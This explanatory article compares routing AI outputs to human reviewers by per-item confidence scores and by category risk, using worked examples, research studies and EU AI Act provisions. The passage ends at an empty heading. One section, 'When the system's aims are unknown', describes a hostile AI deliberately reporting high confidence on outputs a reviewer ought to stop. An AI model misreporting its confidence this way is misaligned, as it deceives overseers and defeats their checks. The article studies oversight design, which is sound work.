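# Choosing which AI outputs go to human review by the risk of their category

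## Two ways to choose which AI outputs a person checks

In human review, people check some of an AI system's outputs and correct or stop the ones they find wrong. An output is any single thing a person could check, such as an answer to a customer, a decision to remove a post, or an action that an AI agent proposes to take. Escalation means sending an output to a human reviewer. The organisation running the system can choose which outputs to escalate by estimating how likely each one is to be wrong, or by considering what kind of output it is (an answer to a medication question, say, or an irreversible payment) and how much harm outputs of that kind do on average.

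People can rarely check every output. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions a week and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each answer. Checking them all would take about 3,300 hours a week, or more than eighty people working full time, who could instead answer the questions themselves. The review budget, meaning the number of outputs people can check in a given period, may therefore be only a few percent of the total.

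A person can also check an output either before or after it takes effect. In review before release, the output waits until a person has approved it, which can prevent the harm but makes the customer wait too. In review afterwards, the output takes effect at once and a person looks at it later. That is good enough for a wrong bill, which the company can correct the next day, but useless for a database that an agent has already deleted. In a random audit, staff choose outputs at random, whatever their score or category, and use this audit sample to estimate how often the system errs, including among outputs that no rule would have picked. The audit stops few mistakes, since a random thousand answers contains about twelve errors if 1.23% of answers are wrong.

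### Scoring each output

The common method gives each output a per-item score, a number meant to show how likely that output is to be wrong or harmful. The score may come from a classifier, a second model acting as judge, or a confidence estimate from the model that produced the output. The organisation picks a threshold, releases the outputs on the safe side of it and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

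Coverage is the share of outputs released without human review, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. For example, if 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a threshold that releases 800 outputs, 8 of them wrong, has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 1%. A stricter threshold might release 500 outputs, one of them wrong, for a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 0.2%, but people would have to review 500 outputs instead of 200.

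How well the threshold works depends on whether wrong outputs get worse scores than right ones. A separate property, calibration, is how closely a score matches the observed frequency of errors at that score. If the scores are calibrated, nine in ten of the outputs with a stated 90% chance of being right will be right. Neither property determines what to do with an output. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of reasoning errors in language models, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may detect that an answer is uncertain and still release it when it needed checking.

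### From reading machines to language models

The method was studied in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, some of which were hard to tell apart because the type was worn or smudged. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the problem as one of statistical decision theory, in which rejecting a character is one of the possible decisions. The paper considers two aims. A designer can minimise the expected risk, using weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision, so that some mistakes can count as worse than others. Alternatively, a designer can minimise the error rate, which counts all mistakes equally, at a given rate of rejection.

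Buyers of character readers had to pay people to process the material the machines rejected. The National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition*, a US government survey from 1961, mentions readers under development that would display an unrecognised character so that an operator could key in the right one. It also calculates how many rejections a buyer could afford. In its example, 50 keypunch operators cost $200,000 a year in salaries. If a $300,000 reader, written off over five years, took over their workload and rejected 40% of documents, 20 operators would stay and the yearly cost would fall to $140,000. The machine would break even at a reject rate of 70%. A buyer could therefore set a high reject threshold to keep misreadings rare and still save money. The same calculation applies to AI systems with little change.

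Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. In the rule's simplest form, a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. If the machine's best guess is right with probability *p*, acting on it has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so the machine should act only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with *c* = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8 and the machine acts whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. If a mistake has a loss of *L* instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/*L*. A per-item rule can therefore account for severity if someone supplies a value for *L*.

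Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class (the label the machine assigns) and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to accept the prediction, and they define coverage and risk for the pair. They asked which combinations of coverage and risk are achievable, such as how much of the input a system can still handle if a user demands at most 2% error. They studied the case in which one of the candidate classifiers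 is perfect. With a finite set of candidates, a system can guarantee zero error by rejecting every input on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree, and the share it rejects shrinks as the data grow. With an infinite set, the same guarantee can force it to reject everything. They also note that the best selection rule in this setting does not come from putting a threshold on a confidence score, which was already the usual practice.

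The practice continues, and for language models it is now usually called selective prediction. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train models directly for a better trade-off between risk and coverage and flag the remaining inputs for human discretion. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, choose the threshold by testing many candidates on a set of outputs with known correct answers. They keep a candidate only if the data reject the hypothesis that the error rate among released predictions exceeds the user's limit, after correcting for the number of tests. In their image-recognition experiment, 5,000 labelled images were enough to hold the error among released predictions to 15%, with a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee applies to the average over all released predictions and assumes that future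 cases resemble the labelled ones.

For a picture of the per-item route as a company might run it today, the fullest example is READY, a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for a given job. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried it on 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. Each agent had to give a verdict and state its confidence as a percentage. READY then looks for the cheapest confidence threshold at which the agent and its reviewers together reach a required reliability, and checks that threshold on cases held back for the purpose. The reliability of the whole is

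coverage × accuracy of released work + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of reviewed work.

If an agent releases 60% of its verdicts at 80% accuracy and passes the rest to reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the combined accuracy would be 84%.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. An agent's average accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much review it will need. Some agents also stated their confidence too coarsely to allow much choice of threshold. One used only five values across all 750 cases. The study did not have people review the escalated cases. It assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, and under that assumption no threshold could have raised overall accuracy above 90%.

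READY's basic measure counts every failure equally. Chatrath and colleagues allow an optional limit on severe losses where failures differ in their consequences, but the routing rule in the clinical audits used confidence alone. The reliability of a score can also change with the subject. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested semantic entropy, a score based on how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. For target error rates between 5% and 30%, the actual error rate differed from the target by an average of 4.1 percentage points for trivia, 7.3 for one set of biomedical questions and 33.2 for another set of medical questions. The last figure may partly reflect the paper's convention of entering the model's ordinary hallucination rate where no answer gets through at any target. Even so, a threshold that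 works well on one subject needs checking before anyone relies on it for another.

### Scoring the category

The alternative starts from the context of an output. A category is a group of outputs that share a topic, a type of user, a language or a type of action, and an output belongs to it whether or not it happens to be right. The organisation measures how often outputs in the category are wrong and sets a severity, the harm done by one uncaught error, in units that it has stated. Then

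context risk = error rate × severity,

which is the expected harm per output in that category. Reviewers' time goes first to the categories where this number is high. An answer about drug interactions goes to a person because answers about drug interactions are risky, even if the model is sure of this one.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), makes a similar distinction between systems that filter inputs before the model makes any prediction and systems that use the model's own output to decide. The filter is simpler to build, works with any model and makes it clear why a case went to a person, but it cannot learn from the model's mistakes on particular cases. The survey's filters mostly look for inputs unlike the training data, not for potential harm, but a category rule has the same strengths and a similar weakness. If 4% of medication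 answers are wrong, a reviewer who takes them as they come reads 24 correct answers for each wrong one, because the category can't be used to tell them apart.

Most real systems mix the two. A company might send every irreversible payment to a person and apply a confidence threshold to everything else. Inspect AI, the open-source evaluation software on which Chatrath and colleagues built READY, lets users require approval for selected types of tool call, which is a category rule even when the rest of the routing depends on scores. A system can also score each item but use different thresholds for different groups. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) calls separate thresholds for different classes or parts of the input space a local reject option, and a single threshold for all inputs a global one.

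*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate mixture of the two methods, designed to deal with discrimination. A program searches a classifier's past predictions for subgroups that seem to get worse outcomes than comparable people. When a new case falls into such a subgroup, the program compares the prediction with the outcomes of similar people from favoured and other groups. Predictions that pass this check are subject to an ordinary confidence threshold. For those that look unfair, the program uses a separate threshold, sending *confident* predictions to a human reviewer and reversing uncertain ones itself. Reversing predictions without human review may be unwise, but the design shows that group membership can change the meaning of a confidence score. Deferral goes further, using a learned rule that also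 takes the reviewer's accuracy into account.

### An example: a health insurer's assistant

An invented example illustrates both methods with numbers. A health insurer's assistant sends customers 100,000 answers a week, in four categories. One unit of harm is the harm done by a wrong answer about opening hours or forms, perhaps a wasted trip. In the table, "insurance coverage" means what a customer's plan pays for, not coverage in the technical sense.

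| Category | Answers per week | Error rate | Wrong answers | Severity | Context risk | Harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and forms | 70,000 | 0.5% | 350 | 1 | 0.005 | 350 |
| Billing | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 5 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Insurance coverage | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 20 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Medication | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 200 | 8 | 16,000 |
| All answers | 100,000 | 1.23% | 1,230 | | | 26,350 |

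The harm column gives the harm the insurer would face with no review. Medication accounts for 2% of the answers, under 7% of the errors and about 61% of the harm. Opening hours and forms account for 70% of the answers and just over 1% of the harm. The overall error rate does not show how harm is distributed across categories, so an insurer that required only a selective risk below 2% could release every answer unread and still meet its target.

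Reviewers can check 4,000 answers a week, which is 4% of the total. If they picked answers at random, they would see about 49 of the 1,230 errors. Assuming they catch 70% of the errors they see, they would stop about 34.

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and using it for all four categories is a simplification. People miss errors for many reasons, including automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. The 70% is not comparable with the 90% in READY, which is the share of all escalated cases that end up right, including those that were right to begin with. The example also assumes that each answer takes equally long to check, that the insurer knows its error rates exactly, and that one severity figure can represent every error in a category, although a wrong answer about medication may have no effect or put someone in hospital.

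## When the category tells more than the score

The insurer's reviewers can check only 4,000 of the 100,000 answers, so the insurer needs to know how much good each check would do. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *S* the severity of an uncaught error, and *k* the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong answers sent to reviewers that they correct or stop. If the answer goes out unread, the expected harm is *pS*. If a reviewer checks it first, the insurer bears the cost of the review, *c*, plus the harm from errors the reviewer misses, which makes *c* + (1 − *k*)*pS* in total. Reviewing is the better choice when

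*p* × *S* × *k* > *c*

with the cost in the same units as the harm. Chow's rule is the special case in which reviewers catch everything, so that *k* is 1.

When the budget is fixed, checking one answer takes time that reviewers could have used to prevent harm from another. The insurer should therefore rank the answers by *p* × *S* × *k* and check from the top of the list until the time runs out. If some answers take longer to check than others, it should divide each answer's product by the minutes needed to check it before ranking them.

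The rule doesn't account for reviewers sometimes changing right answers to wrong ones, which can matter where errors are rare. Suppose the insurer's reviewers do this to 1% of the right answers they see. For medication answers, 4% of which are wrong, the new errors would cancel about a third of the benefit of review. For answers about opening hours, only 0.5% of which are wrong, reviewers would introduce more errors than they fix.

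Each review is worth less when reviewers catch fewer errors, but an organisation that has promised a fixed level of reliability then has to review more cases. Chatrath and colleagues repeated their analysis of clinical audits with different assumptions about how often reviewers resolve a case correctly. When they lowered the assumed rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target, every case had to go to a person.

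### What the category adds

Suppose a check is worth making only if it prevents more than 0.7 units of harm on average. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the rule becomes *p* × *S* > 1. A medication answer, with a severity of 200, should then be reviewed if its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.5%. The threshold is 5% for an answer about insurance coverage and 20% for a billing answer, while an answer about opening hours is never worth reviewing, even if it is certainly wrong.

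If the scores are calibrated in every category, a stated 3% chance of error means the same for billing as for medication, and the category adds no information about *p*. The category still determines the severity and perhaps the catch rate, which is enough reason to send the medication answer to a reviewer and release the billing answer.

An assistant's confidence can be calibrated over all answers together without being calibrated within each category. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence in 1,000 billing answers and 1,000 medication answers, and 950 of the billing answers and 850 of the medication answers are right. Overall, 90% are right, as stated, but the medication answers are wrong three times as often as the billing answers. In this case the category also improves the estimate of *p*.

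At the other extreme, right and wrong answers within a category have the same distribution of scores. The score is then useless for choosing among them, and the best estimate of *p* for each answer is the error rate of its category. Multiplying that rate by the severity gives the context risk. In this case, if catch rates and checking times are equal, applying the value-of-review rule means ranking categories by context risk.

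Most scores fall between these extremes. The AUROC is a common measure of how well a score ranks outputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A calibrated score can still rank outputs poorly. If the assistant states 96% confidence in every medication answer and 96% of them are right, the score is perfectly calibrated for medication answers but has an AUROC of 0.5 on them.

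### The two rules on the insurer's answers

Suppose the insurer's 4,000 lowest-scoring answers contain 20% of the errors in every category, five times as many as a random 4,000 would contain. The category rule instead sends reviewers all 2,000 medication answers, which have the highest context risk, and 2,000 random answers about insurance coverage, the category with the next highest. A mixed rule also sends all the medication answers but uses the score to pick the 2,000 coverage answers. Suppose those 2,000 answers contain 60% of the coverage errors.

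| How the insurer picks 4,000 answers | Errors sent to reviewers | Errors stopped | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49 | 34 | 738 |
| Lowest scores overall | 246 | 172 | 3,689 |
| All medication, 2,000 random coverage answers | 180 | 126 | 12,600 |
| All medication, 2,000 lowest-scored coverage answers | 320 | 224 | 14,560 |

The category rule stops fewer errors than the score rule but averts more than three times as much harm, because the score rule ignores severity. It gives a wrong answer about a drug no more weight than a wrong answer about a form, and 64 of the 80 medication errors reach customers without review.

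If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread, both assumptions about the score in this example correspond to an AUROC of about 0.75. To match the category rule, the score would need an AUROC of about 0.95, so that the 4,000 lowest-scored answers contained 68% of all errors. The mixed rule is already close to the best possible with a score of the assumed quality. Ranking every answer by its own probability of error times its severity, as the value-of-review rule strictly requires, would avert less than 1% more harm.

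The result depends on how much the severities differ. If a medication error were only as harmful as a coverage error, with a severity of 20, the category rule would send reviewers 4,000 coverage answers and avert 2,800 units, compared with 1,673 for the score rule. If every error had a severity of 1, the category rule would still choose coverage answers, because that category has the highest error rate, but reviewers would stop only 140 errors, compared with 172 under the score rule. Using both rules would again be better than using either alone, because the lowest-scored half of the coverage answers would contain about 82% of that category's errors, and reviewers would stop about 230 of them.

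### Evidence that favours categories

The insurer's score was assumed to be equally good in every category, but real scores often aren't. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues examined how a single confidence threshold affects different groups. They trained image and text classifiers of the time on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. For one dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may still need a diagnosis.

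Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by the cue and the true answer, then raised the threshold and measured accuracy among the predictions that remained. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap widened from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. On the other three datasets, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

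The cause was many confident mistakes in the worst groups. Jones and colleagues describe each prediction by its margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. A threshold removes the predictions whose margins are closest to zero. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves, one centred one standard deviation above zero and the other half a standard deviation below it. Without a threshold, the model is right 84% of the time in the better group and 31% in the worse one. With a threshold of one standard deviation, it is right on 96% and 18% of the predictions that remain.

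These results show what can happen but not how often, because the researchers picked datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading cues. The groups also depend on the true answer, which nobody has when deciding what to review. A hospital could send every X-ray without a chest tube to a radiologist, but it couldn't pick out those with undiagnosed fluid. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate in all groups, raising the threshold helped every group.

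Recent AI agents show a similar mismatch between confidence and success. One question in the clinical audits that Chatrath and colleagues used was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent may answer yes or no, or call the case indeterminate because data are missing or the evidence is medically ambiguous. Indeterminate can be the correct answer. The table combines the results of all 16 systems on the 375 cases that were not used to choose the thresholds.

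| Agent's verdict | Share correct | Average stated confidence | AUROC within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% | 0.639 |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% | 0.611 |
| Indeterminate, lack of data | 54.4% | 83.9% | 0.614 |
| Indeterminate, medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% | 0.668 |

Between the best and worst classes, the share of correct verdicts fell by 52 percentage points, while stated confidence fell by less than 10. When agents called a case medically ambiguous, they were wrong more than three times as often as their stated confidence implied. The type of verdict depends on the agent's answer, so it is not quite a category in the sense used for the insurer, but an organisation can still use it for routing once the agent has finished.

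How well a score ranks outputs can also depend on the task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the confidence of small language models to decide which questions to pass to a larger model, which took the place of the human reviewer. They measured how well low confidence picked out the errors that the larger model would correct, which combines the probability of error with the catch rate. The average AUROC was 0.705 for sorting texts by topic and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for a test of knowledge and reasoning. That test had plenty of correctable errors. Passing the best possible half of the questions to the larger model would have given an accuracy of 33% to 36%, depending on the model family, while choosing half by confidence gave 20% to 25%.

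Hossen and colleagues also ran each test in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked all the questions together by confidence, the share they passed on differed between languages by as much as 30 percentage points. Giving every language the same quota removed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. This suggests that the unequal treatment had achieved little, though such a gap might be justified if the small model made more correctable errors in some languages.

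A model's stated confidence can be a good guide to its accuracy, but this varies by model. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a sensitive request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the top rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. For Llama 3.1 405B, only 76.3% of the top-rated predictions were right, below its overall accuracy of 80.0%. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 87% of its predictions, and these contained 80% of its errors, so reviewing only the other 13% would have uncovered a fifth of the errors.

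The difficult topics also differed between models. The two Claude models predicted their own responses to requests involving hate speech almost perfectly, while GPT-5.2 was right only 82.2% of the time on that topic. An organisation that changes models therefore cannot assume that its old list of risky categories still applies.

The same score threshold can select very different numbers of outputs even when the model doesn't change. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Eight versions of the setup differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. Their accuracy against human coders' labels was nearly the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yet flagging every output with a score below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of the outputs to human review under one version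 and 41.0% under another.

With Yorke's default setup, the threshold flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. With the version that reasoned step by step, it flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were about as accurate as the full set. This may be partly because of how the score was measured. It was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen point in its output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer. The experiment shows that a team can lose nearly all of its human review by changing a prompt, without seeing any loss of accuracy, but it doesn't establish that reasoning makes models overconfident.

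A category rule would have kept the number of reviews constant, but only if something other than the classifier identified the category. Yorke's sample included 60 questions that human coders had placed under Public Lands. The eight versions gave these questions 480 labels, 440 of which disagreed with the coders' labels. That error rate makes the category an obvious candidate for review, but the model put most of these questions under other topics, chiefly International Affairs and Government Operations, so a rule based on the model's labels would have missed them.

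### Evidence that favours scores

Within each of the four verdict classes in the clinical audits, stated confidence still ranked verdicts somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.67. These figures pool all 16 systems, so they may partly reflect differences between systems rather than an agent's ability to rank its own verdicts. They are also lower than the 0.75 in the insurer's example. If the AUROC there were 0.65 and the scores followed bell curves, the lowest-scored quarter of the coverage answers would contain about 44% of that category's errors instead of 60%. The mixed rule would then avert about 13,700 units of harm, about 1,100 more than choosing those answers at random.

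The within-class results show that confidence adds information to the class, but they don't rule out that the class also adds information to confidence. Chatrath and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from these results that a class-specific rule would do no better than a threshold that ignores the class. Another of their comparisons suggests that the class does add information.

In that comparison, they tested a rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to a person and applies a confidence threshold to the rest. On average, the rule sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for the threshold alone, because indeterminate verdicts were correct only 49.3% of the time and definite ones 75.7%. They had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time, since an indeterminate verdict may be right. For a target reliability of 76%, the rule reduced the share of GPT-5.4's cases needing review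 from 39.2% to 31.2% but increased DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share from 44.0% to 54.9%.

Their remaining objections to the class rule are reasonable. The rule sets a minimum amount of review that no threshold can reduce, and it would keep sending indeterminate verdicts to people even if agents became good at them. They also acknowledge that an organisation that can use both kinds of information would do better than with either alone.

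The largest test of routing by score is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

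Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's requirement that AI-supported reading be no more than 20% worse, but it does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

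Radiologists spent much less time to get these results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work, which means an average of about 1.1 readings per examination if the usual procedure takes two. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such trials.

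A score worked so well here partly because mammograms in a screening programme all belong to much the same category. The possible error is always a missed cancer, so severity varies far less than it does between a wrong opening hour and a wrong dose. The score is also unusually good at ranking. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, screening software achieved an AUROC of 0.928, and the older of the two versions tested gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. But it gave the top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of these would have had a single reader.

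In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the score determined only which ones got a second reader. The trial therefore did not test whether a score can determine which outputs to release unread. Because the software also marked suspicious areas, the trial cannot separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks. It also had no group in which a category, such as age or breast density, determined who got two readers.

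### When the system's aims are unknown

In all of these studies, misleading scores were mistakes, but a system with aims of its own might deliberately report high confidence in the outputs that a person ought to stop. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for limiting such a system's discretion by group. In its model, an AI chooses which people receive a treatment. A treatment that helps is worth 1, one that fails is worth −1, and no treatment is worth 0. The AI's preferences either match its designer's or are exactly opposed to them, and the designer cannot tell which.

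The designer knows how often the treatment succeeds in each group, such as an age group. For each group, the designer can fix the share of people to treat and restrict how informative the AI's data about individuals can be. The designer then judges a policy by a weighted average of its best and worst possible results.

Suppose a treatment would help 4/9 of the people in a group, and an AI with unlimited information must treat 4/9 of the group. If the AI is well-meaning, it picks everyone who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. If it is hostile, it picks only people who would not, for a payoff of −4/9. A designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case values this policy at −1/9 and would do better to treat nobody. Now suppose the data cannot single out anyone whose chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and the AI must treat 1/6 of the group. The best case falls to 1/6, but the worst case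 improves to −1/18, and the policy's value rises to +1/36.

Fixing the share of people to treat does not by itself make delegation safer. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unlimited, every unit of gain in the best case comes with one unit of loss in the worst case. To improve that tradeoff, the designer has to restrict the AI's information.

They also derive an order in which to withdraw trust. In their example, the treatment succeeds for 4/9 of people aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 of those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, the AI loses its discretion over the oldest group first, then the middle group and finally the youngest. The AI keeps discretion longest over groups whose success rate is close to one half, where treating and not treating are equally good, because the designer can better limit the damage from a hostile AI there.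 Once the AI has no discretion over a group, the designer treats everyone in it or no one, whichever is better on average.

In one variation of the model, the AI reports each person's chance of benefiting instead of filling a quota, and the designer treats everyone whose reported chance is at least one half. This can never do better than fixed quotas and may do worse, because a hostile AI can influence how many people receive the treatment as well as which ones. The same objection applies to any threshold on a system's own stated confidence. It is weaker for a score from a separate classifier, as long as the system can't deceive that classifier.

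The model does not include human reviewers, so it does not determine which outputs people should check. In the model, a cautious designer withdraws the AI last from the groups with the most uncertain outcomes, because a blanket decision does worst there. This order differs from a ranking by context risk. A human reviewer would be a better alternative than a blanket decision, and those groups might then be the first to send to a person.

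## Dividing outputs into categories

The insurer in the example divides its answers by subject, which affects how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Other factors can matter as much. Severity depends on the user, since a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a patient might take. Error rates may differ between languages. For an agent, the type of action matters, especially whether anyone can undo it. An organisation has no error rate for a feature it has just launched, so it can put all of that feature's outputs into a separate category until it has one.

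Features such as topic and language overlap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for grouping conversations with its Claude models by topic, reports that Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely to discuss elder care. If a company finds more errors in Japanese, the cause may be the subjects that Japanese users ask about. In that case, a rule based on language would send reviewers many harmless answers.

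An organisation has to know an output's category before releasing the output. The X-ray groups that Jones and colleagues studied don't meet this requirement because they depend on the true diagnosis. The categories should also differ in context risk, or there is no reason to review one before another, and each must contain enough outputs to measure its error rate. It should also be hard for a user or the AI system to move an output into a less closely reviewed category by rewording it. Rewording can easily change a category based on subject, since software usually infers the subject from the user's own words. The type of account or the function an agent calls is harder to disguise.

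### Categories from the law

The European Union's AI Act contains a ready-made list of risky uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from unacceptable uses, which the Act bans, to minimal or no risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in *Annex III*. The annex, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

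The entries are fairly specific. Credit scoring is on the list, but software for detecting financial fraud is not. Setting prices for individual health insurance customers is listed, but answering their questions about medication is not. The insurer's pricing software would therefore normally be high-risk, while its assistant would not be listed, even though 2,000 of the assistant's answers carry 16,000 units of harm a week. The assistant might still count as high-risk if it qualified as a medical device.

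The EU AI Act classifies whole systems, not single outputs. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the classification depends on the intended purpose the provider specifies. The category is therefore easy to know in advance, but it is too coarse for allocating reviewers' time. Every output of a recruitment tool has the same legal status, whether it rejects an applicant or corrects the format of a date.

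The provider also makes the first judgement about the category, even though it benefits from a lower one. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning, register the system and show the documents to national authorities on request.

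*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The article also covers awareness of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of that bias.

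Article 14 does not generally specify which outputs a person must check. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule is based on the category of the output, so it applies however confident the system is. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be very harmful.

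None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons included delays to technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

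### Categories from expert rules

People who know a subject can also write rules that identify where a model is reliable. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested such rules with a model that detected toxic comments. In conditional delegation, people decide before deployment which kinds of input they trust a model to handle, and the model acts only on those. Other outputs can go to a human reviewer or another system.

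In the experiment, each region was the set of comments containing a chosen keyword. If a participant chose the word "you", the system would report every comment that contained it and that the model classified as toxic. This rule worked well for Wikipedia because the model could distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

Lai and colleagues trained the model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. They recruited 240 crowdworkers, half of whom wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for comments from Reddit, which the model had not seen in training. Within each half, the researchers assigned 30 people to each of four conditions. The first group could search the comments and see how the model had labeled them. The second could also see which words had led the model to label a comment toxic. The third had all of this and a list of the 15 words the model relied on most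 often. The fourth worked without the model and wrote keyword rules, which reported every comment containing a chosen word. Each person had to write at least ten rules and earned a bonus for reporting many toxic comments and few harmless ones. The researchers left six people out of the analysis for failing a check.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both datasets, the model was more precise when restricted to the regions people had chosen than when used alone. Conditional delegation also beat plain keyword rules on Wikipedia comments. It did not on Reddit comments, where the group that saw the list of 15 words did significantly worse than the plain keyword group when the researchers applied all of each person's rules together.

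The list seems to have misled people. Only six of the 15 words gave better precision on Reddit than the model had on its own. One common swear word was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia, but Reddit users often wrote it in harmless comments. In each group that saw the model's Reddit verdicts, between 55% and 59% of people chose the word, while it was not among the ten most popular choices in the plain keyword group.

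A stricter score threshold would not have made the model reliable on Reddit. Even when it reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, 42% of its reports were wrong. But Lai and colleagues compared people's rules with the model at its ordinary setting, so the experiment doesn't establish that the rules would beat a strict threshold. It also provides little evidence about missed errors, because the system ignored comments outside the chosen regions. The participants were mostly not experts, and the model was much weaker than current ones. Still, the Reddit result is a good reason to treat an expert's list of safe categories as a guess until someone has measured the error rates on the organisation's own data.

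### Categories from real traffic

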